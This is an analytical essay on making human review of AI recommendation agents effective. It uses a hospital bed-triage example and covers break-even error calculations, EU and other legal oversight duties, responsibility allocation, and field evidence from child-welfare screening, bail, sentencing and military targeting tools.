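In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse human review with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on imperfect evidence. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from her response bias, or how readily she reports an error given the same evidence.

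Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two patients, and 80 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 32 errors and leaves 48. She also overturns 5% of the 920 right ones, which adds 46. The total is 94 errors, compared with 80 if she had accepted every recommendation.

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds:

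p × h > (1 − p) × f

h ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p

With 8% of recommendations wrong, the right-hand side of the second line is 11.5, so the reviewer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. She is only eight times as likely. She would break even if she corrected 57.5% of the wrong ones, or if she overturned about 3.5% of the right ones instead of 5%.

The more accurate the agent, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its recommendations. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would correct eight errors and introduce 49. She would reduce the total number of errors only if the agent were wrong more than about 11% of the time. A hospital that updates its agent should therefore test the review again, even if the same doctors are doing it.

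More simply, the break-even condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, only 32 of 78 (41%) were right. A hospital can check this by examining only the overridden cases, without knowing how many errors the reviewer missed.

The next table shows what happens if the reviewer changes her threshold for overturning a recommendation or becomes better informed.

| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors remaining |
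|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| The reviewer in the example | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to overturn | 40 | 74 | 114 |
| Same sensitivity, slower to overturn | 14 | 9 | 75 |
| Better informed, slower to overturn | 42 | 9 | 47 |

The rows with the same sensitivity use a standard version of the theory, which assumes that a reviewer's doubt follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another, centered on a higher level of doubt, for wrong ones. If she corrects 40% of the wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of the right ones, the curves are 1.39 standard deviations apart. Keeping that distance fixed, one can calculate what share of the wrong recommendations she would correct if she overturned 8% or 1% of the right ones. The last row simply assumes that better information lets her correct 53% of the wrong recommendations while overturning 1% of the right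 ones.

Telling doctors to be more sceptical may therefore do harm, because it can change their threshold without making them better at finding errors. Greater caution helps this reviewer a little, but 75 errors is about the best she can achieve by changing her threshold. A large improvement requires better information or more skill.

The calculation also counts every error equally. If correcting a wrong recommendation prevents much more harm than overturning a right one causes, the review may be worthwhile even though it raises the number of errors. In the example, the average harm prevented by a correction must be more than 1.44 times (46 ÷ 32) the average harm caused by a mistaken override. When there are more than two options, the reviewer can also replace one wrong recommendation with another, which makes the condition stricter.

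Failing this test doesn't prove that the hospital should let the agent decide. AlgoSoc cites work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that identifies eight roles people may expect a "human in the loop" to play, and improving accuracy is only one of them. Patients may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision. But if the hospital keeps the doctor's review for that reason, it can't claim that the review makes the agent safer.

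### What counts as a wrong recommendation

The example assumes that somebody can identify the 80 wrong recommendations. Langer and colleagues note that anyone who applies the theory to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. For the two patients, the choice is between counting lives and counting years. If a doctor who counts lives overrode the agent to correct it, an auditor who counts years would record the override as an error.

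The hospital could judge recommendations by three standards and report the results separately. A recommendation is factually wrong if it depends on a mistake, such as an incorrect age or an unrecorded refusal of treatment. It breaks an agreed rule if, for instance, marital status changed the order of the patients even though the hospital had ruled that out. It is wrong on reflection if a panel that has read both files and heard the case for each patient rejects it by a large majority, such as eight out of ten.

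If the panel splits five to five, neither choice is an error by this standard, so the hospital should leave the case out of the calculation. A doctor who departs from the agent's advice in such a case is using her own judgement rather than correcting a fault. Panels have their own prejudices, so agreement among ten colleagues is evidence about a moral question but doesn't prove the answer.

Some unfairness shows up only across many recommendations. Suppose that in 100 close cases between a man and a woman with equally good prospects, the agent recommends the man 80 times. That pattern is probably unfair, even though each recommendation might be defensible. A doctor who sees three such cases a month is very unlikely to notice it, so somebody else must compare the recommendations across the whole year.

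### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out oversight duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
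- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

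These articles cover power and knowledge better than motives, and Sterz and colleagues find little in the text that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias, since exhaustion and other biases can be just as damaging. They add that the article mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. This division matters on a hospital ward because the developer can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital can give the doctor enough time to act on it.

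The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include triage of emergency patients, so this date could apply to an agent in an emergency department. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, which could apply to an agent regulated as a medical device.

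A system already in use before the relevant date must follow these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless. A hospital shouldn't rush an agent into service to qualify for this exemption. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the amendment left the core requirements unchanged, and the reasons for those requirements already apply to patients.

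Leaving the final decision to a doctor doesn't exempt a hospital's AI system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. The draft covers only classification, and guidance on how to comply is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

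Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law allows exceptions, for example with explicit consent, but generally requires safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. It sets stricter limits when the decision uses health data.

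An agent that only advises may still fall under Article 22, because of a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency and the bank could leave the applicant without protection by dividing the process between them.

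The ruling concerned a credit score passed to another company, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a recommendation on a hospital ward. But if an outside company supplied the recommendations and doctors almost always followed them, a patient could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The hospital's best answer would be evidence that its doctors consider each case and sometimes reject the recommendation for good reasons.

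Canada and California regulate the final decision more directly. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids health insurers to let AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide, and the tool may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of people. This limit on group data addresses a weakness of any agent that learns from other patients. But neither the directive nor the law guarantees that the person who decides has enough time or information.

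Checking compliance is also difficult. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive. A hospital can combine the two by using a checklist for matters such as access rights and staffing, and a short simulation with planted errors to test whether its doctors can detect them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) supports such testing, since it defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

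### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He compared what 41 policy documents from around the world require of overseers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. They also let agencies and developers shift responsibility to that person.

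Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of oversight works, and the public would be able to review this evidence. He doesn't propose removing the overseer.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have sometimes caught a system's errors, and that nobody should dismiss oversight before establishing what would make it effective. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight can't work, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that a particular arrangement does work. The break-even calculation shows why that demand is reasonable, since a reviewer who catches 40% of errors can still make decisions worse overall if she overturns too many good recommendations.

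A stronger objection is that Green's approach could block an agent that would improve on current practice. Doctors who decide alone also make mistakes, and few hospitals have had to prove that they allocate beds fairly. The hospital can address this objection by comparing doctors alone, the agent alone and doctors with the agent on the same simulated cases before using the agent with real patients. If doctors with the agent do no better than doctors alone by the hospital's chosen standards, a doctor's involvement does not justify buying the agent.

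### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a paper of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made the operators think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. A doctor could be in the same position if a screen showed "no treatment limits recorded" when the agent had failed to load that part of the file.

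One reply is that the person in this position isn't morally responsible, since the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out excuse an operator who fails to correct a fault she can't know about. That is sound as a moral principle, but a manager or a newspaper may still blame her. Another reply is that doctors who expect no blame may become careless. Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability can make overseers more attentive, though it can also add to their stress and deter them from overriding the agent.

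It is better to divide responsibility in advance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. They also call for explicit links between an agent's actions and people who know they are responsible for them. For the triage agent, the developer would answer for faults in the software, a named medical director for the weights and the decision to use the agent, and the hospital's management for staffing. The doctor would answer for how she considered the two patients, given what she could know at the time. The hospital should put this division in writing and tell doctors that following the agent does not excuse ignoring an obvious fact, and that they will not be penalised for overriding it in good faith.

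### Safeguards beyond the single reviewer

Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. The doctor checks individual recommendations in real time, others look for patterns across many cases and can have the agent retrained or redesigned, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene, which they tried out in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other, so adding people helps only if each has a distinct task.

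A second reader can reduce errors or add to them, depending on whether both readers must agree to overturn a recommendation. Suppose a colleague as good as the reviewer in the example reads only the 78 recommendations that she wants to overturn, and an override stands only if both agree. If they make mistakes independently, about 13 corrections and two mistaken overrides will remain. The total falls from 94 errors to about 70, with only 78 extra readings. If both instead read all 1,000 cases and either could overturn a recommendation alone, there would be about 120 errors. Colleagues who trained together tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual benefit of requiring agreement would be smaller.

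However, requiring agreement reinstates about 19 of the 32 errors that the first doctor had corrected, and it makes disagreeing with the agent harder than agreeing. A fairer procedure would also send the second reader some cases in which the doctor accepted the recommendation, without revealing what either the doctor or the agent chose. When the decision about a bed can't wait, the first doctor should make it and the second reader should examine the case afterwards.

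For later review, an override log should record the agent's recommendation, the doctor's first and final choices, her reason, and any fact the agent lacked. If several doctors override the agent because its inputs don't include a patient's refusal of ventilation, the builder should add that input. The log should also include reasons for some of the decisions in which the doctor agreed with the agent. Otherwise, only doctors who disagree have the extra work of giving reasons, and reviewers can't see when a doctor agreed because she had "no time to check".

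Auditors then need to check accepted recommendations as well as overrides. In the example, the reviewer accepts 922 recommendations, of which 48 are wrong. An auditor who checks 200 of these at random would find about ten errors on average. Finding ten would be consistent with roughly 25 to 83 errors among the 922, so a small audit gives only a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewer misses. The auditors should report to someone who didn't choose the agent and whose budget doesn't depend on it.

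Patients and families can notice things that no record contains, such as a misunderstanding about what the patient had agreed to. They can appeal only if they know that an agent took part. For the uses listed in Annex III, Article 86 of the AI Act will give people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The hospital should tell families in plain language how the agent was involved, and a doctor who took no part in the decision should hear the appeal.

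An appeal about an intensive-care bed may come too late to help the patient. The hospital therefore needs an urgent appeals process that takes an hour or less, and a slower review that can change the policy for later patients. It shouldn't read a lack of complaints as approval, because the relatives of a dying patient may have neither the strength nor the information to object.

The hospital can also design the team of people and agents to look for bias. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitoring program that alerts the overseer to outputs that may be unfair, so that she knows which to check. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes a more active partnership, in which the agent calculates measures of fairness and points out possible moral blind spots,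 and the person contributes knowledge of the context. Either can challenge how the system works. They then discuss what should change, the person makes the final decision, and the system records the reasons.

On the ward, such an agent might report that women had received 35% of the contested beds over six months, although their expected benefit was as great as the men's. This report is useful because no doctor could have compiled it from memory. The doctors might then find that the patients' own wishes explain the difference, or that the survival model underestimates women's chances.

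Jonker and colleagues illustrate their framework with an example from negotiation but offer no evidence that the framework reduces bias in practice. Somebody must still choose the measure of fairness, and Jonker and colleagues explain that equality, need and contribution can each support a different outcome. A monitor built from the same data as the agent may also miss the same problems. If it raises too many false alarms, doctors will ignore it or overturn good recommendations more often. The hospital should therefore test the monitor by the same break-even condition as the reviewer.

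Someone on every shift must have the authority to switch the agent off without asking the developer or waiting for a committee. The hospital should agree beforehand which events require this, such as a failure in the patient records or several recommendations that fail to account for the same important fact, but staff should also be free to act on a suspicion. Switching the agent off is a real option only if the ward can work without it, so doctors should regularly practise allocating beds from the files alone. Before the agent goes back into use, a person who had no part in building it should confirm that the developer has found and corrected the cause.

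## What systems in service have shown

Most of the deployed systems that researchers have studied predict outcomes, such as whether a child will enter foster care or whether police will arrest a defendant again. They did not learn from people's judgements about what ought to happen, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether an agent would give good moral advice about the last bed. The findings on how professionals treat advice in real cases do carry over to such an agent, and laboratory evidence of over-reliance can only suggest how professionals would act in those cases.

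A prediction becomes moral advice once somebody decides what should be done in response to it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that the same prediction is consistent with many different recommendations. In the court systems described below, officials chose by hand which recommendation follows from each prediction, whereas an agent trained on judgements learns this from the people who made them.

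### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate them all. An investigation burdens a family, but a missed case can end in a child's death.

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given call screeners a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the original version worked. Two models drew on county records about everyone connected with the call, including earlier contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal records and behavioural health. One model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the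 child. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score that any child in the case received from either model.

If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approved. Below 18, she could disregard the score without approval. She also heard the caller's report and could look up the county's records herself.

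The tool changed which calls the county investigated but not the overall share, which stayed at about 45%. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory label, or would have qualified had the tool existed at the time, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

A technical fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores. Most of these were close to the correct scores, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake.

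The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. The visits suggest that they had good reason to, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

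This is some of the best evidence that people can correct an agent in real work, but the circumstances favoured the screeners because the missing facts were still in the records and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If an agent has learned a prejudice from its judges, a doctor can't look up the correct answer in a record. The screeners also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault behind them. A hospital should therefore store the inputs behind every recommendation, recalculate a sample from the original records each night, and investigate any difference.

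### Race, poverty and the county's reply

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the scores alone. Following the scores would have produced an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When the screeners decided, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) attributes the reduction to screeners overriding erroneous decisions.

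The tool did not necessarily widen the gap compared with earlier practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool arrived. Both findings can be true if the scores were more unequal than the screeners' own judgments and the screeners only partly followed the scores. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the right children were investigated, because nobody knows the true rate of abuse in either group.

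*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research arguing that families in the child welfare system already live under excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools like Allegheny's build those biases into their scores. Families that rely on public benefits and clinics also leave more records for the models to use than families that pay for private help. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining complaints that Allegheny's tool could discriminate against people with disabilities.

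*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes an ethical analysis that Allegheny County obtained before launching its tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, conceded to StateScoop that the data contain biases, but said that such tools make workers' decisions less biased than "gut alone". That is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the tool, but it doesn't answer the complaint that poor families are exposed to a kind of scrutiny that richer families can avoid. The county has kept its tool, while Oregon announced in 2022 that it would drop a similar one.

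### Whether a score protects children

Before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years.

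Over the following months, the children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The p-values were 0.068 for injuries and 0.046 for the index, so neither result is secure. Grimon and Mills had chosen the components of the index before the trial, but not how to combine them. In an earlier abstract, they reported a 29% fall in injuries, which is another reason for caution about the exact figure.

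The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated the same share of families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Yet the children they left alone turned out to be safer than those left alone by teams without the score, and investigators found injuries on a larger share of the children they visited (about 11%, against 6%). Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the score, teams didn't have to piece together a long family history and could give more attention to what the caller had just reported. In line with this, nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those in which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

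The score may also have made investigations fairer in the trial. Without it, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. With it, the rates were close. But the size of this effect is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors access to a risk score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries, because a report depends on who happens to see the family.

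The Colorado result is the more useful of the two for the hospital. It supports giving doctors a forecast that summarizes information they would otherwise have to search for, and letting them weigh it against what they learn at the bedside. The teams never received a recommendation about which patient deserves the bed, so the result doesn't show that one would help.

### Bail

After an arrest, an American judge may release the defendant without payment or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of jurisdictions use, scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. It bases these scores on the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

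Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the assessment in a random half of 1,891 cases. They counted a decision as correct if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have missed court or reoffended, or released someone who would have done neither.

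Nobody can observe what a defendant held on bail would have done if released, but random assignment still makes it possible to measure how many errors an assessment prevents. In an invented example, a judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants with or without the assessment. Without it, 15 of the 60 reoffend, and with it, 13 do. Because defendants were assigned at random, the two groups of 100 contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so the judge must have moved two of them from release to bail. To keep releases at 60, she must also have released two people who would not reoffend and who would otherwise have faced bail. The assessment has therefore prevented four errors per 100 cases, which can be calculated without knowing the total number of errors.

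In the actual trial, the assessment raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation from 69.9% to 75.5% but didn't significantly change the error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found no substantial effect on racial differences but some signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men. An agent can therefore affect two groups in opposite directions while barely changing the average decision.

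In Utah, judges were harsher than the assessment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files, without a hearing. One can calculate from the published shares that when the assessment favoured release, seeing it reduced how often judges imposed cash bail, but only from about 80% of cases to about 72%.

Imai and colleagues also criticise the basic idea of a risk score, because it predicts what will happen without intervention and ignores what intervention would change. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending if released and 38% with cash bail, and another has 25% and 10%. The risk score is higher for the first defendant, although bail would prevent far more crime by the second. A hospital would make the same mistake if it gave a bed to the patient most likely to die without it, even if the bed could hardly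 help. Imai and colleagues propose scores that take both possibilities into account and let officials state how much they regret detaining someone needlessly. They haven't yet built such a score for any court.

### How a recommendation protects the judge

Judges in Kentucky already received risk predictions when the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in June 2011. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants. This allowed Albright to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions.

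Decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that rise may have occurred because the new law also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the threshold. She also found an increase of about 15 percentage points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious without an algorithm.

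Her explanation is that judges risk less when they follow a recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, they can share the blame with whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation, although they can't show what the judges were thinking. The same protection could do harm on a hospital ward, because a doctor who expects to take all the blame for an unusual choice, but only part of it for a recommended one, has a reason to follow advice she doubts. The hospital's written division of responsibility should remove that difference as far as possible.

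### When an override expresses a different value

Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the threshold for recommending diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all offenders recommended for diversion.

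Judges were especially reluctant to follow the scores when the offender was young. Youth predicts reoffending, so it raised the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less culpable. The policy increased the chance of incarceration for young offenders by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have increased it by 15 if judges had fully complied with the scores.

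The scores changed who went to prison but did not reduce the total number, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. This is strong evidence that judges often misjudge risk, and it contrasts with Dane County, where the recommendation alone did worse than the judge. But reoffending alone can't show that an override was wrong if the judge accepted a higher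 risk for a reason the algorithm ignored, such as mercy.

The discretion that let judges protect young defendants can also reintroduce prejudice. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

### Military targeting

The evidence on military targeting is much weaker, because outsiders can't examine the systems or the decisions. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article about a system called Lavender, published in the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The article relies on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

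According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and according to the article, the main check was whether the target was male. The officers also said the army knew from a manual check of several hundred selections that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

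The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It confirmed that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. The review times and the error rate are claims by anonymous officers, and no independent body has published the records that could confirm or refute them. Officers could spend 20 seconds examining a target and still comply with the military's rule, so the rule alone can't settle the dispute.

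Official statements since then have concerned principles. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for preserving human control and judgement when armed forces use AI in decisions that endanger people. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, but the United States and China did not. Neither statement established how long anyone had spent reviewing a target in Gaza.

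### Reading the override rate

A hospital that keeps the right records can learn how its doctors use the agent without relying on anonymous witnesses. The override rate is the easiest figure to count, but it can fall either because doctors disagree with the agent less often at first or because they keep to their own choice less often when they do disagree. The hospital can measure the two separately if the system stores each doctor's first choice before showing the recommendation. The table gives an invented example.

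| | First choice differed from the agent's | Doctor then kept her own choice | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| June, if doctors and agent agree more | 12% | 50% | 6% |
| June, if doctors give way more | 20% | 30% | 6% |

If the doctors defer to the agent more often, they may be relying on it too much, or they may have learned that it is usually right. Planting errors in the agent's advice can show which, because doctors who have become careless will miss more of them. If the doctors initially agree with the agent more often, an update may have improved the agent, or the doctors may have absorbed its preferences after months of use.

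A rising override rate can also have several causes. The agent may have got worse after a software update, the hospital may have started to admit patients unlike those the agent learned from, or doctors may have discovered a fault that was always there or lost trust after one widely discussed mistake. The hospital should look at when the rise began and what reasons doctors gave. A sudden rise across all doctors soon after an update suggests a fault in the agent, while a rise among a few doctors suggests a difference in training or opinion. Whatever the cause, the hospital should check whether most of the additional overrides were right before it tries to lower the rate.

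The overall rate can also move in the opposite direction from the rates for each type of case. Suppose that in January doctors override 20 of 100 contested recommendations and 2 of 100 routine ones, which is 11% overall. In June they override 12 of 50 contested recommendations and 6 of 150 routine ones. The overall rate falls to 9% because fewer recommendations are contested, even though the rate rises from 20% to 24% for contested cases and from 2% to 4% for routine ones. The hospital should therefore report each type of case separately.

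It should do the same for each group of patients, and record whom each override helped and whom it harmed. Suppose the agent recommends 100 women and 100 men for contested beds, and doctors override 20 of the recommendations for women and 5 of those for men, each time in favour of a patient of the other sex. Then 85 women and 115 men get a bed, and an audit of the agent alone would miss this disparity. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Albright that found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. Equal override rates don't prove fairness, since doctors may be accepting biased recommendations at the same rate for every group.

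### Outcomes, time and complaints

After an override, the hospital should record what happened to both patients and compare their survival with the agent's forecasts. Simply comparing it with the survival of other patients could mislead, because doctors tend to override in the hardest cases. Suppose doctors override 20 recommendations, which affect 40 patients. The forecasts imply 26 survivors if the doctors had followed the agent and 24 under the choices they made. If 29 survive, the doctors may have had information that the agent lacked, although with so few patients it could also be luck. The hospital would need data from several such periods before drawing a conclusion about survival.

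The trials offer a more reliable method. The hospital could withhold the recommendation in a random half of cases while still showing every doctor the survival estimates. It could then compare survival, who gets the beds and the time taken in the two halves. This would also provide some of the evidence that Green wants before an institution relies on human oversight. An ethics committee should approve the plan, but withholding advice of unproven value is easier to justify than giving it to everyone without a test.

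The average time spent on each review can hide rushed ones. If doctors spend five minutes on 80% of cases and 20 seconds on the other 20%, the average is still just over four minutes. The hospital should report the share of reviews that are too short for anyone to have read both files, by hour of the night and by number of patients waiting. It should measure activity in the files, since a case can stay open on the screen while the doctor is elsewhere. A long review may still be careless, but 20 seconds is too short for a careful one. If short reviews cluster on busy nights, the hospital should lower its limit on cases per hour.

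Complaints are too few to measure how often the agent fails, but they can reveal a kind of failure that nobody was counting. For each one, the hospital should record the patient's group, the agent's recommendation, whether the doctor followed it, and what the family says the file left out. Staff should be able to complain in the same way, anonymously. If two families independently report that the agent ignored a refusal of treatment, the hospital should search all recent cases for the same failure.
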